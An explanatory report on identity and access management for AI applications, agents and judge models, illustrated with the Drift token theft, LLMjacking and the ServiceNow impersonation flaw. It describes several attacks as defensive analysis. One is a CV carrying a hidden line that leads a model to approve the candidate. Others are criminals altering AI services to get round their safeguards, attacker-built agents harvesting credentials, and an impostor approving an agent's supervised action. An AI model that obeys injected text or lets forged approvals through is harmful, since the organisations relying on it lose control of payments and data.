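# Application, agent and judge identities in AI systems

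## The four kinds of identity in an AI deployment

Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of rules and tools an organisation uses to decide who or what its computer systems recognise, what each may do, and when that access ends. It developed around employees who sign in at a screen and programs that repeat the same routine.

A company that uses a large language model (a program trained on text that produces text) soon adds applications that call the model, agents that use it to carry out tasks, and other models that check the results. Each of these needs access to something. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. According to other figures it cites, only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

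### The basic terms

An identity is the record a system uses to recognise one particular person or piece of software, and it applies only in its own setting. The Digital Identity Guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) note that one person can have several digital identities. An online service may also have detailed records of an account without any record of who is behind it.

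Access involves three operations. Identification is claiming to be a particular party, as when an adjuster at an insurance company types her user name. Authentication is proving that claim, which she does with her password and a code from her phone. Authorisation is deciding what she may then do, such as open household claims but not the payroll. A credential is anything she presents to prove who she is or that she has a right to act.

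*Introduction to identity and access management*, a 2018 primer from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), adds two principles. Users should have only the access their work requires (least privilege), and the organisation should be able to tie every action to the user who performed it.

Programs also hold credentials. The simplest is a key for an application programming interface (API), the channel through which programs exchange requests. An API key is a long string of characters that one program sends to another with each request. Many keys and tokens work for anyone who holds them, including a thief who copies one. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, Bill Fisher and Ryan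 Galluzzo therefore warn that static API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity. Stronger designs tie the token to a private key that stays with the rightful holder, so a thief cannot use the token alone.

A program that runs unattended usually uses a service account, which Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* defines as an account for an application or computing workload "rather than a person". On Google's platform, a service account has no password and cannot sign in through a browser. It belongs to a project, whereas a staff account belongs to a directory of users.

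Often a program needs something that belongs to a person. The crude solution is for her to hand over her password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists what goes wrong. The program has to store the password and can reach far more than it needs, for as long as it likes. Anyone who breaks into the program gets the password as well. And she can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others. OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the shared password with a separate token. His example is a woman who wants a printing service to print photographs that she keeps with a photo-sharing service:

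1. The printing service asks for access to her photographs, normally by sending her browser to an authorisation server, which issues tokens and which the photo-sharing service trusts.
2. She signs in at that server and agrees. The printing service never handles her password.
3. The server gives the printing service a grant, a credential that stands for her consent.
4. The printing service sends the grant back together with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token.
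5. It presents the token to the photo-sharing service, which checks it and releases the photographs.

The access token has a lifetime and a scope, which lists what the token gives access to. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the printing service can use to get a new access token of the same or narrower scope when the old one expires. A program that acts for itself needs no such consent. It presents its own credentials to the authorisation server and receives a token for resources that it controls or that someone has already arranged for it to use.

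### One claim, from invoice to score

An imaginary insurer illustrates how these identities work together. A human adjuster handles household claims in a web application. The application summarises documents by calling a language model that an outside company runs. An agent reads policies and can pay claims of up to £500. A reviewer model has to approve each payment before it is sent, and a grader model scores a sample of finished claims every night. A policyholder submits a £340 invoice for a broken window.

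1. The adjuster signs in to the web application. She acts under her human identity and presents a password and a code from her phone.
2. The application sends the invoice to the model provider and gets a summary back. It acts under its application identity and presents an API key. The provider's records name the insurer's application and say nothing of the adjuster.
3. The adjuster assigns the claim to the agent, which looks up the policy. It acts under its agent identity and presents a short-lived token. If the token names both agent and adjuster, the policy database can log who did the work and for whom; that arrangement is delegation. Had the agent used the adjuster's own login, the log would show only her, and that is impersonation.
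4. The agent finds that the policy covers windows and requests a payment of £340. It presents a different token, which is valid only for payment requests.
5. The payment service holds the request and sends it to the reviewer model. The reviewer acts under a judge identity. It returns an approval, signed with a key of its own so that the agent cannot forge one.
6. The payment service checks the agent's token, the £500 limit and the reviewer's signature, then instructs the bank under an application identity. The service is ordinary code outside any model, and it is the policy enforcement point: the component that allows or refuses each request.
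7. At two in the morning the grader reads the claim in the log and scores it. It acts under a second judge identity and presents the token of a service account that can read the log and write to a table of scores. Managers consult that table when they decide whether to raise the agent's limit.

The adjuster's password appears only in step 1. Every later step rests on a credential that software holds.

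### Four classes and three tests

The classes differ in who chooses the action, on whose authority it happens, and what someone would gain from a false identity or verdict.

| Class | Who chooses the action | On whose authority | What a false identity or verdict would obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human identity (the adjuster) | The person | Her own, within her job | Every claim she can open and every decision she can take |
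| Application identity (the web application) | A developer, in advance | The insurer's, whoever is using the program | Model calls at the insurer's expense, and any data the key opens |
| Agent identity (the claims agent) | A model, while it works | A user's, or a standing authority from the insurer | Policy records, and payments up to the limit |
| Judge identity (the reviewer and the grader) | A model chooses a verdict; another party acts on it | That of whoever decided that the verdict counts | Approval of a bad payment, or a good score for a bad agent |

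The web application uses a model but is still an application, because a developer decided in advance what goes to the model and what happens to the answer. If the insurer rebuilt the application so that the model chose which system to query next, it would need an agent identity.

*Islands of Agents* (Mogull, 2026) distinguishes two forms of authority for agents that companies build themselves. Some agents act on behalf of a particular user and should never exceed her permissions. Others are autonomous, which means they act for no particular user and are themselves the principal, the party whose rights apply. The claims agent works on the adjuster's behalf when she assigns it a claim. If the insurer let it work through a queue of small claims overnight, it would become autonomous, even with the same model and tools, and a different party would be responsible for its payments.

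"Judge identity" is a working label, since no standard name exists. It covers a reviewer model, which approves or blocks an action before it runs, and a grader, which scores finished work. Both are easy to leave out of an inventory of accounts because neither can move money. However, a forged approval is worth £500 to a dishonest claimant, and a run of inflated scores could persuade managers to raise the limit for all later claims.

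One program can hold several identities. Otsuka and colleagues divide non-human identity by technical layer: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the delegated authority. The claims agent has all of these at once, and on a busy day the insurer may run hundreds of copies of it, each a separate process. Conversely, if the insurer builds the agent and the reviewer on the same trained model, they still need separate identities, or the agent could approve its own payments.

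### What conventional IAM takes for granted

Conventional IAM assumes that each account belongs to one accountable person or one predictable program, that its permissions change little from month to month, that it has clear start and end dates, and that a successful login is a fair indication of the holder's intent.

The adjuster satisfies all of them. NIST wrote its Digital Identity Guidelines for people like her. The guidelines use "person" to mean a natural person, and they do not explicitly address authentication between machines or a program's access to an API on somebody's behalf. The insurer opens her account when she joins, changes it when she moves department and closes it when she leaves. The pattern fails if she lends her login to the agent, because the log then shows her name beside payments she never saw. Fisher and Galluzzo describe this kind of lending as a common way of giving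 agents access.

An application identity is hard to tie to a single accountable party when two programs share an account. Google Cloud warns in its guide to service accounts that an investigator may be unable to trace activity to the right program, because the audit logs record the service account that made a change but not the application that used it. If one of the programs shuts down, nobody can tell whether the account is still needed. Permissions also accumulate as developers add functions that need more access and forget to remove access they no longer need. Google advises giving each application its own account and managing the two as a unit, so that the account is retired when the application is.

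None of these four assumptions holds for an agent. An agent is a program, but an unpredictable one. Fisher and Galluzzo write that agents given a broad instruction can try several routes to a goal and may use tools or data that nobody expected. Permissions that are harmless when a person uses them with judgement become a risk when an agent inherits them, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has also warned. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent when its necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", whether its identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how it might convey what it intends.

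Another of their questions concerns an agent that combines data from several sources. The claims agent may be allowed to read both a policy and a medical report, yet produce a summary of the two that the adjuster is not allowed to see. Checking access to each source separately would miss this. Mogull, the Cloud Security Alliance's chief analyst, argues that an autonomous agent needs more than a service account because it makes decisions. He cites a survey by the alliance in which only 18% of organisations were highly confident that their current IAM could handle such identities.

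A judge identity mainly breaks the link between login and intent, and a list of its permissions doesn't reveal the problem. The reviewer model can read a claim and approve or refuse it, so on paper its account is among the least powerful the insurer has. The NCSC primer offers a better measure. It counts users as privileged if their access can cause change well beyond their own jobs, and its examples include people who approve financial payments. Its guidance concerns people, but the reasoning also applies to a model that does the same work. The reviewer can also authenticate correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. If the insurer replaces the model behind the account with a cheaper one, the account looks the same, but its verdicts may differ.

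### Why an agent is hard to authenticate

Human authentication ultimately depends on a physical person. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, an applicant first presents evidence of who she is. The provider checks the evidence, opens an account and binds authenticators to it, such as a password or a device that holds a secret key. At each later login, she shows that she still controls them. A fingerprint or face can serve as one factor because it verifies someone who is physically present, but NIST accepts it only together with a physical authenticator.

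Otsuka and colleagues find nothing in an agent that could serve this purpose. Anyone with access can copy a model file, a software image or an API key as often as they like, and no cryptographic mark distinguishes the copy from the original. Many agents keep no memory from one task to the next, and some exist only for a single call. An agent's behaviour cannot identify it, because the same input may lead to different actions on different occasions. The instructions, tools and credentials that define the claims agent can all change between the day the insurer registers it and the moment it pays a claim.

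The usual substitute is to authenticate the running process. SPIRE, a widely used system, places a small program on each machine. When a process requests a credential, that program checks which user account the process runs under, which software image it came from, and which cloud machine it is on. If these details match the registered entry, the process receives a signed identity document that it can show to other services. A rogue program on the same machine cannot get the claims agent's credential just by requesting it.

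This is a real gain, and it answers a narrow question. Otsuka and colleagues object that every current method authenticates the container and leaves the content unexamined, by which they mean the model, its instructions and the purpose of its next step. They conclude that identity systems for agents need a fresh design from first principles. Fisher and Galluzzo disagree, or at least start elsewhere: they regard OAuth and the standard behind SPIRE as a foundation that organisations can build on today, and they trace most present trouble to old bad habits such as shared passwords and keys that never expire. Mogull too would work with existing tools, one type of agent at a time. The two positions are less far apart than they sound. Existing standards can establish which agent is calling and limit what it can reach, and much of the insurer's risk lies there. None of them can establish that the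 agent's next payment is one that the adjuster would have wanted. (Whether agents should form a formal class of their own is a separate dispute among standards bodies.)

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can have a true identity, a valid credential and correct permissions, and still do damage on behalf of someone who has none of these. Norm Hardy named this failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The staff had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could record statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing file. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for his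 debugging notes, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write over the billing records.

The compiler had the right to write to that file, but the customer did not. Hardy blamed the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", its operator and its user, because the compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies one file and carries the right to write to it. The operator would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for his notes, which had to be a capability he already had.

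The claims agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the adjuster's authority to read files and the insurer's authority to pay. A policyholder has neither, but he benefits from both if he can influence the agent, and a piece of text may be enough to influence a language model. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the NCSC, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does so.

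Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they do not treat commands and data differently. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In SQL injection, an older attack, text from a web form ran as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database does separate commands from data, so they can mark the visitor's text as data. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a full cure, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike the classical confused deputy, which designers can fix. Capabilities would still help the insurer by limiting what the agent can access, but they do not determine which of its rights the agent will use after it has read a stranger's letter.

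The remaining task is to limit the damage, and David C puts most weight on fixed safeguards outside the model. He recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing, a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Taken strictly, the rule would stop the claims agent from paying anything once it had opened the policyholder's invoice. The insurer can come close to it by having the payment service check the amount, payee and policy number against its own records, using ordinary code that the wording of an invoice cannot influence. The reviewer model is a weaker barrier than the list of steps suggests, because a sentence hidden in the invoice reaches both models if the reviewer reads the same invoice as the agent.

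## Stolen application credentials: the Salesloft Drift breach and the resale of model access

An attacker who holds an application's credential gets whatever access the application's permissions cover, because other systems treat the attacker as the application. The attacker does not need to trick the application into anything. In August 2025, this happened to hundreds of companies within about ten days through Drift, an AI chat product.

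Drift is a chatbot for company websites. Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, bought it in 2024. According to The Record, companies usually connect Drift to their other systems to keep track of conversations with customers. One such system is Salesforce, an online service that holds contacts, sales and support correspondence. The attackers used Drift's application identity, which had the same access regardless of who was chatting. No published account attributes any part of the theft to Drift's language model, although the headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* calls Drift a "third-party AI agent".

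### How the tokens came to be in one place

Each customer connected Drift to Salesforce through OAuth. Someone at the company approved the connection, and Drift received tokens that represented that approval. Drift needed the tokens every time a visitor started a chat, so it stored them in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account. That account held credentials for many companies' Salesforce records.

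In its case study *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), the security firm SpecterOps explains that whoever broke into Salesloft's AWS environment could also get into its customers' Salesforce instances. Customers who switched on Drift had extended their security boundary into another company's cloud, though SpecterOps suspects that most of them saw only an approved app.

Salesloft published its findings in early September, after an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. According to the statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, from March to June 2025 the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where developers store code. During those months they downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens.

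The attackers' move from GitHub to AWS is the least certain part of this account. SpecterOps attributes it to the deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub, which made AWS only as secure as GitHub. That is plausible, but CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub, how they reached AWS, or why the tokens were there.

### Ten days in August

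Google's threat researchers published the first detailed public account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and attributed the campaign to a group they track as UNC6395. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, later published a log of the intrusion into its systems, timed to the second. SecurityWeek gives the date when the connection resumed.

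| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known use of the stolen tokens against Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | The attackers read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, using tokens from a separate product, Drift Email |
| 12 August | They log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce |
| 17 August | They copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke every Drift token for Salesforce, and Salesforce removes Drift from its app marketplace |
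| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google extends its warning to every token stored in Drift or connected to it |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
| 7 September | The connection between Salesforce and Salesloft resumes |

The number of victims depends on the definition. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, when Salesloft explained the GitHub intrusion, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News. The lower figure excludes any victim that did not disclose the breach. Cloudflare refers to hundreds, which is consistent with both figures.

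The attackers exported records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases from Salesforce. At Cloudflare, they spent several days, on and off, counting records and learning how the support team worked. The export took just over three minutes and contained the text of support cases and customers' contact details, but no attachments. The attackers deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

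One advantage of central storage was that Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel all the Salesforce tokens at once. But they did so three days after Cloudflare's data was taken, and Cloudflare learned of the breach only three days after that. Cloudflare then disabled the Drift user account, revoked the client ID and secrets (the application's own name and password) and removed all Salesloft software. It also disconnected every other outside product from its Salesforce system, reconnected them one at a time with new secrets, and began changing those secrets weekly.

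Google found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. It had received valid tokens and accepted them.

### Why multi-factor login did not help

Multi-factor login, such as the adjuster's password and phone code, checks a person's identity when they sign in. An administrator who connects Drift to Salesforce may well have to pass this check. After that, the tokens serve as proof of her consent, and Drift uses them at any hour with nobody present. The connection would be useless if Salesforce demanded a phone code each time a visitor opened a chat. A thief who has a token can therefore skip the login, however carefully the customer's staff sign in.

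The attackers took both access tokens and refresh tokens. A stolen access token works only until it expires, which is usually soon. A refresh token typically lasts much longer, and a thief may be able to use it to get new access tokens until someone revokes it.

Hardt's OAuth standard ties each refresh token to one application, and an application that has its own secret must present that secret with the token. This would stop a thief who found only the token. It protects less against someone inside the application's own systems, where the secret may be as easy to find as the token. Salesloft's statement does not make clear whether the attackers had both.

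Because the intruder used Drift's credential, the intruder's queries appeared in the victims' logs under the name "Drift connection user", mixed with Drift's ordinary work. Larsen and colleagues therefore told companies to look for unusual activity by that user. Cloudflare could tell the intruder's requests from Drift's only by circumstantial details, such as network addresses and the names of the programs that sent the requests.

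### Secrets inside the stolen records

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. The attackers searched the exported records for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores large company databases. Support correspondence is a good place to find these. Cloudflare does not ask customers to send keys, but some paste a key, or a log containing one, into a message while troubleshooting.

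Suppose a small retailer included its Cloudflare token in a support case with Cloudflare, which kept the case in Salesforce. Drift had access to Cloudflare's Salesforce data, and Salesloft held Drift's tokens in AWS. A break-in at Salesloft therefore exposed the retailer's token, even though the retailer had no contract with Salesloft and may never have heard of Drift.

Cloudflare wrote its own tools to scan the stolen text and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity on any of them. On 9 August, three days before the attackers entered Cloudflare's Salesforce, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was no longer valid. Cloudflare could not tell where they had got it, though another Drift customer was one possible source. Cloudflare reported no successful use of any of these tokens, but it expects the attackers to use what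 they took in later, targeted attacks.

Revoking the Drift tokens did not cancel these secrets. Each one gave access to a different system, and only that system's owner could cancel it, so Google and Cloudflare told companies to search their own records for keys as well as disconnect Drift.

### Stolen keys to the models themselves

The thieves in the Drift case used stolen credentials to reach records, but others want access to the model itself. Suppose someone copies the API key that the imaginary insurer's web application uses with its model provider. The key may not give the thief access to any claim files, but it lets them use an expensive service that is charged to the insurer.

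Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this "LLMjacking". In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) described an early case in which attackers took cloud credentials from a server with a known software flaw. Their tools could check whether a credential worked with any of ten AI services. Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that stands between users and the services they want. A seller can load a proxy with many stolen credentials and give customers access through it. The customers never see the credentials, and the seller can replace any that stop working.

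Brucato estimated the worst case for a victim from published prices and limits. One provider allowed 500,000 tokens of text per minute in each of four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

A thief who uses the whole allowance also leaves none for the owner, whose own applications then stop working.

The victim appears in the logs as the caller because a provider identifies callers by their credentials. In Brucato's example, the AWS log recorded the victim's account, user name and key, along with the caller's network address and software. An investigator can see from the entry whose key was used, but can learn little about who used it. When access passes through a reseller, even the network address may be that of the reseller's proxy. The standard AWS log also omits the text of prompts and answers unless the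 account owner turns on further logging, so a victim may know how much the stolen use cost but not what the prompts and answers contained.

The content people generate with stolen credentials can do more harm than the charges they run up. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139, and it later named four of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* alleges that members collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources, used them to access accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own, and altered the services to bypass their safeguards. Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made images with them. Much of the output was sexual imagery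 of celebrities. Because the requests used customers' credentials, the AI service's records would have tied those images to companies that had nothing to do with them.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. Suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers, blaming one another. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. This accusation comes from an interested party, but it suggests a business with regular customers.

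### The market in 2026

By 2026 the resale of model access had become an organised trade. Sysdig reports an underground market that sells this access at scale. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoys it had set up to look like exposed AI services, and traced a supply chain with separate stages for finding, testing and selling access.

The fullest account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published in November 2026 and based on Mandiant's work for victims. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, technology companies and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Some lost up to $1 million, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to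 $1m* (Muncaster, 2026).

According to Google, some criminals break in and collect access, while others run "LLM mixers", which pool the stolen keys and sell cheap use of leading models (Heaton, 2026, *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*). One mixer, Jet Night, offers an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month. An attacker once used stolen keys to make over 500,000 calls for Jet Night in less than eight hours. On its public channel, Jet Night has admitted to outages, which Google thinks happen when victims notice the charges and revoke their keys.

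David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, advises ordinary users to treat a price far below the provider's own as a warning sign. This is sound advice because a seller who paid for the usage could not stay in business. A single day of $100,000 in charges equals the monthly fees of almost 1,700 Jet Night subscribers. The victim can lose many times what the thief earns.

Some attackers use stolen keys to run models for further attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, cites research by the security firm Bitsight on an autonomous hacking tool that criminals sell on forums and run on stolen AI keys.

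Attackers are also using agents to steal credentials. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a case from the second quarter of 2026. The attacker, who probably wanted money, broke into an organisation's cloud and built a group of agents from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), they also fixed errors and switched network addresses without a human operator. In the Drift campaign, twelve days passed between the first known use of a token and the revocation. A defence that depends on people noticing a theft and telling each other about it is too slow to stop an attack that takes only hours.

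Salesforce authenticated Drift, and model providers check API keys, but these checks prove only that the caller has a copy of the credential. Jadhav (2026), in *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, rightly concludes that identity systems need to authenticate machines as well as people, but a stolen copy can still pass the check. The useful remedies make a copy harder to use or reduce what it can do.

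### What would have limited each theft

Short lifetimes help when time passes between the theft of a credential and its use. A token that someone pasted into a support case a year ago is harmless if it expired the same week. Resellers also depend on keys that keep working. *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* (三村, 2026) describes a case, found by FortiGuard Labs, in which attackers ran paid models with a long-term AWS key. A key that lasted an hour would have had little resale value. It would not have prevented every loss, because an hour of heavy use is still expensive and a thief who controls the machine that requests new keys can keep requesting them.

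Short-lived access tokens would have done little to limit the Drift breach while refresh tokens could be used to renew them. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to set session timeouts in Salesforce, which shortens the life of a stolen session. Cloudflare's weekly change of secrets might have come too late to stop an intruder who finished in five days. Hardt's standard describes a stronger measure, in which the server issues a new refresh token at every renewal and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real application both have a copy, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token, and the server can detect that something is wrong. This could have exposed the campaign, which lasted at least ten days, well before 20 August.

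Binding each token to a private key would have defeated the simplest thefts. Storm-2139 collected credentials that customers had left in public, and a bound token copied from a web page is useless without its key. A mixer could not use one either. The Drift case is harder because the attackers were inside the environment that held the tokens, and they could have taken the private keys too if both were in the same store. Binding would have helped only if the keys were in hardware or a separate service that does not release them. Even then, the attackers could have used the tokens from within Drift's systems for as long as they stayed there.

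A narrow scope limits what an attacker can reach with a valid token. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which would not seem to require read access to its whole history of support cases. Cloudflare does not say exactly which permissions the connection had, but it now advises companies to give each outside product the least access it needs and never to give a vendor an administrator account. The Drift Email tokens are evidence that narrow access works, because the attackers could use them to reach only the mailboxes specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts in the same organisations.

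Scope also mattered in the FortiGuard case, where the stolen key had full administrator rights. If its owner had limited it to one task unrelated to AI, the thief could not have run a model with it. That limit isn't possible for a key whose purpose is to call a model. The insurer could restrict its web application to the one cheap model it uses for summaries, which would make the key less attractive to a reseller, but the reseller could still sell access to that model.

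Spending limits are the most direct remedy for stolen model keys, though they would not have helped Drift's customers, because the attackers bought nothing. In Brucato's example, using a single region would cut the worst case to $11,520 a day, and a limit of 5,000 tokens a minute in that region would cut it to about $115. A thief could still use up the allowance and shut out the owner. The insurer's adjusters would then get no summaries until someone replaced the key, but that is better than a six-figure bill. An alert without a hard limit is much weaker, since losses can reach $100,000 before anyone reads it. David's advice to treat AI keys like credit cards fits here, since card issuers set limits. However, a spending limit would not keep a victim's name off the images that Storm-2139 produced, because producing them takes only a few requests.

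A company can often restrict a credential to listed network addresses without waiting for its vendor to redesign anything. The insurer's model key should work only from the insurer's own servers, so that requests from a reseller's proxy are refused. Many of the Drift attackers' requests came from rented servers or through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates, and a list of only Drift's real addresses would probably have blocked them. The list has to be exact, because one of the two addresses the intruder used at Cloudflare belonged to AWS, where Drift also had its systems, and a rule allowing all AWS addresses would have let him in. Even an exact list does not stop requests from an approved machine, and the Drift attackers had already been inside Drift's own environment.

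## Agents acting as the wrong user: the ServiceNow vulnerability

A flaw in ServiceNow's AI products would have taken less effort to exploit than the Drift attack, which required stealing a separate token for each company's records. Until October 2025, anyone who knew a secret that was the same for every customer could act as any user of a customer's system by giving that user's email address. The attacker could then use an agent behind the same interface to get a permanent administrator account.

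ServiceNow runs an online platform where large companies handle support tickets, equipment orders and other internal requests. Each company has its own copy, called an instance, which may also hold financial, health and customer records. Aaron Costello, who led research at the security firm AppOmni, found the flaw, called BodySnatcher, and published his analysis in January 2026.

### The affected products and the repair

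The flaw, CVE-2025-12420, involved two components. The first, the Virtual Agent API, lets outside chat programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams pass messages to ServiceNow's chatbot. The second, Now Assist AI Agents, adds model-driven agents to the platform.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, ServiceNow repaired most of its hosted instances on 30 October and gave patches to customers who run their own. It announced the flaw publicly on 12 January 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) lists the repaired versions as 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. AppOmni gives 5.0.24 as the earliest affected version of the agent application, while ServiceNow's entry in the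 public vulnerability catalogue, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives 5.0.26.

ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. It told CyberScoop it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, and on 14 January the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. However, an impostor's actions would have run under a real user's name and might be hard to find afterwards.

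Later reports of attacks on ServiceNow concern other flaws. The Hacker News (2026) describes one that ServiceNow fixed on 5 June 2026, and ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform* covers another from July. ServiceNow later said the June activity probably came from researchers or from customers testing their systems.

### A shared secret and an email address

When a message arrives from an outside chat program, ServiceNow has to identify which application sent it and which person that application is acting for, and it got both wrong.

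The platform recognised an application by a fixed secret that served as the application's password. ServiceNow shipped its new AI agent connections with the same secret for every customer, so someone who learned it from one instance could use it at every other instance where those connections were active. The platform could not distinguish a customer's own application from a stranger's program that sent the same secret. The secret alone gave little access, because the platform treated the sender as an unknown outsider until the sender named a user.

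The platform identified the person by her email address. According to ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*, if a user's address in Slack or Teams matches the address in a ServiceNow profile, the platform treats her as authenticated and does not ask her to link her account. This can be reasonable when Slack or Teams has already signed her in. But other people may know her address, so the application that sends it has to provide the proof of her identity. Anyone with the shared secret could pose as that application, and so could impersonate an administrator just by supplying the administrator's address.

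As in the Drift breach, multi-factor login did not help, because this route bypassed the login page. It also bypassed single sign-on, where one company login opens many services.

Either error would have mattered less without the other. If each customer had had a different secret, an attacker would have needed to steal that customer's secret to get in. Requiring a second factor during linking would have stopped even an attacker with the right secret. Costello recommends the second factor because thieves can steal even a long, complex secret.

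The same kind of mistake occurs in some servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that many of the servers it examined reuse an earlier authorisation without checking that the new request comes from the same caller. It proposes tying authorisation to the caller each time a tool runs.

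### From a false login to an administrator account

Costello considered the two errors fairly minor on their own. ServiceNow's older chatbot can only follow workflows that a developer laid out in advance, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. An impostor could have messaged the support staff in a colleague's name, but the replies would have gone to a preset address that the impostor did not control.

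Agents let an attacker do much more with a false login, partly because the attacker could reach more of them than customers realised. Costello found that any active agent could run through the chatbot's internal workflows if the calling user had permission, although people generally believed that an agent could run only on a channel where the customer had deployed it. ServiceNow's separate interface for outside agents required a login, but the chatbot interface led to the same internal systems without one.

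One of these agents, the Record Management agent, had a tool that could create a record in any table. It was among the example agents that ServiceNow supplied to every customer. ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records, so the agent could create an administrator.

The agent's permissions came from whoever called it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes two controls. An access control list determines who may call an agent, and a "run as" setting determines whose permissions the agent uses, which by default are the caller's. Someone impersonating an administrator would pass the access control list check, and the agent would then receive the administrator's roles.

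The last safeguard was human approval. ServiceNow had put the record-creating tool in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before it acted. But it asked in the same conversation, so the impostor could approve the request as the administrator. Human approval protects a company only if the platform has properly checked the approver's identity.

In Costello's demonstration, he impersonated an administrator for one conversation, and the agent used that administrator's rights to create a new account with full administrator rights, which he could then log in to normally. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining permissions beyond those granted. ServiceNow could end the impersonation by changing the secret, but any account an impostor had already created would remain until the customer found and removed it.

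Some definitions of escalation by agents would not cover this case. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) counts an action as escalation if it falls outside the smallest set of actions needed for the user's request. The Record Management agent did exactly what its apparent user requested. A defence that compared its actions with the request would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the user's identity.

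ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", according to NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*. That fits Costello's view that the agent's power made the false login so serious. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date. The score supports "severe", but AppOmni offers no comparison with other cases, and the company sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents.

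### Limiting what an agent inherits

ServiceNow changed the secrets and removed the Record Management agent. Costello points out that customers can build equally powerful agents, so he advises them to review each agent before it goes live and to switch off those they no longer use. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents idle for more than 90 days.

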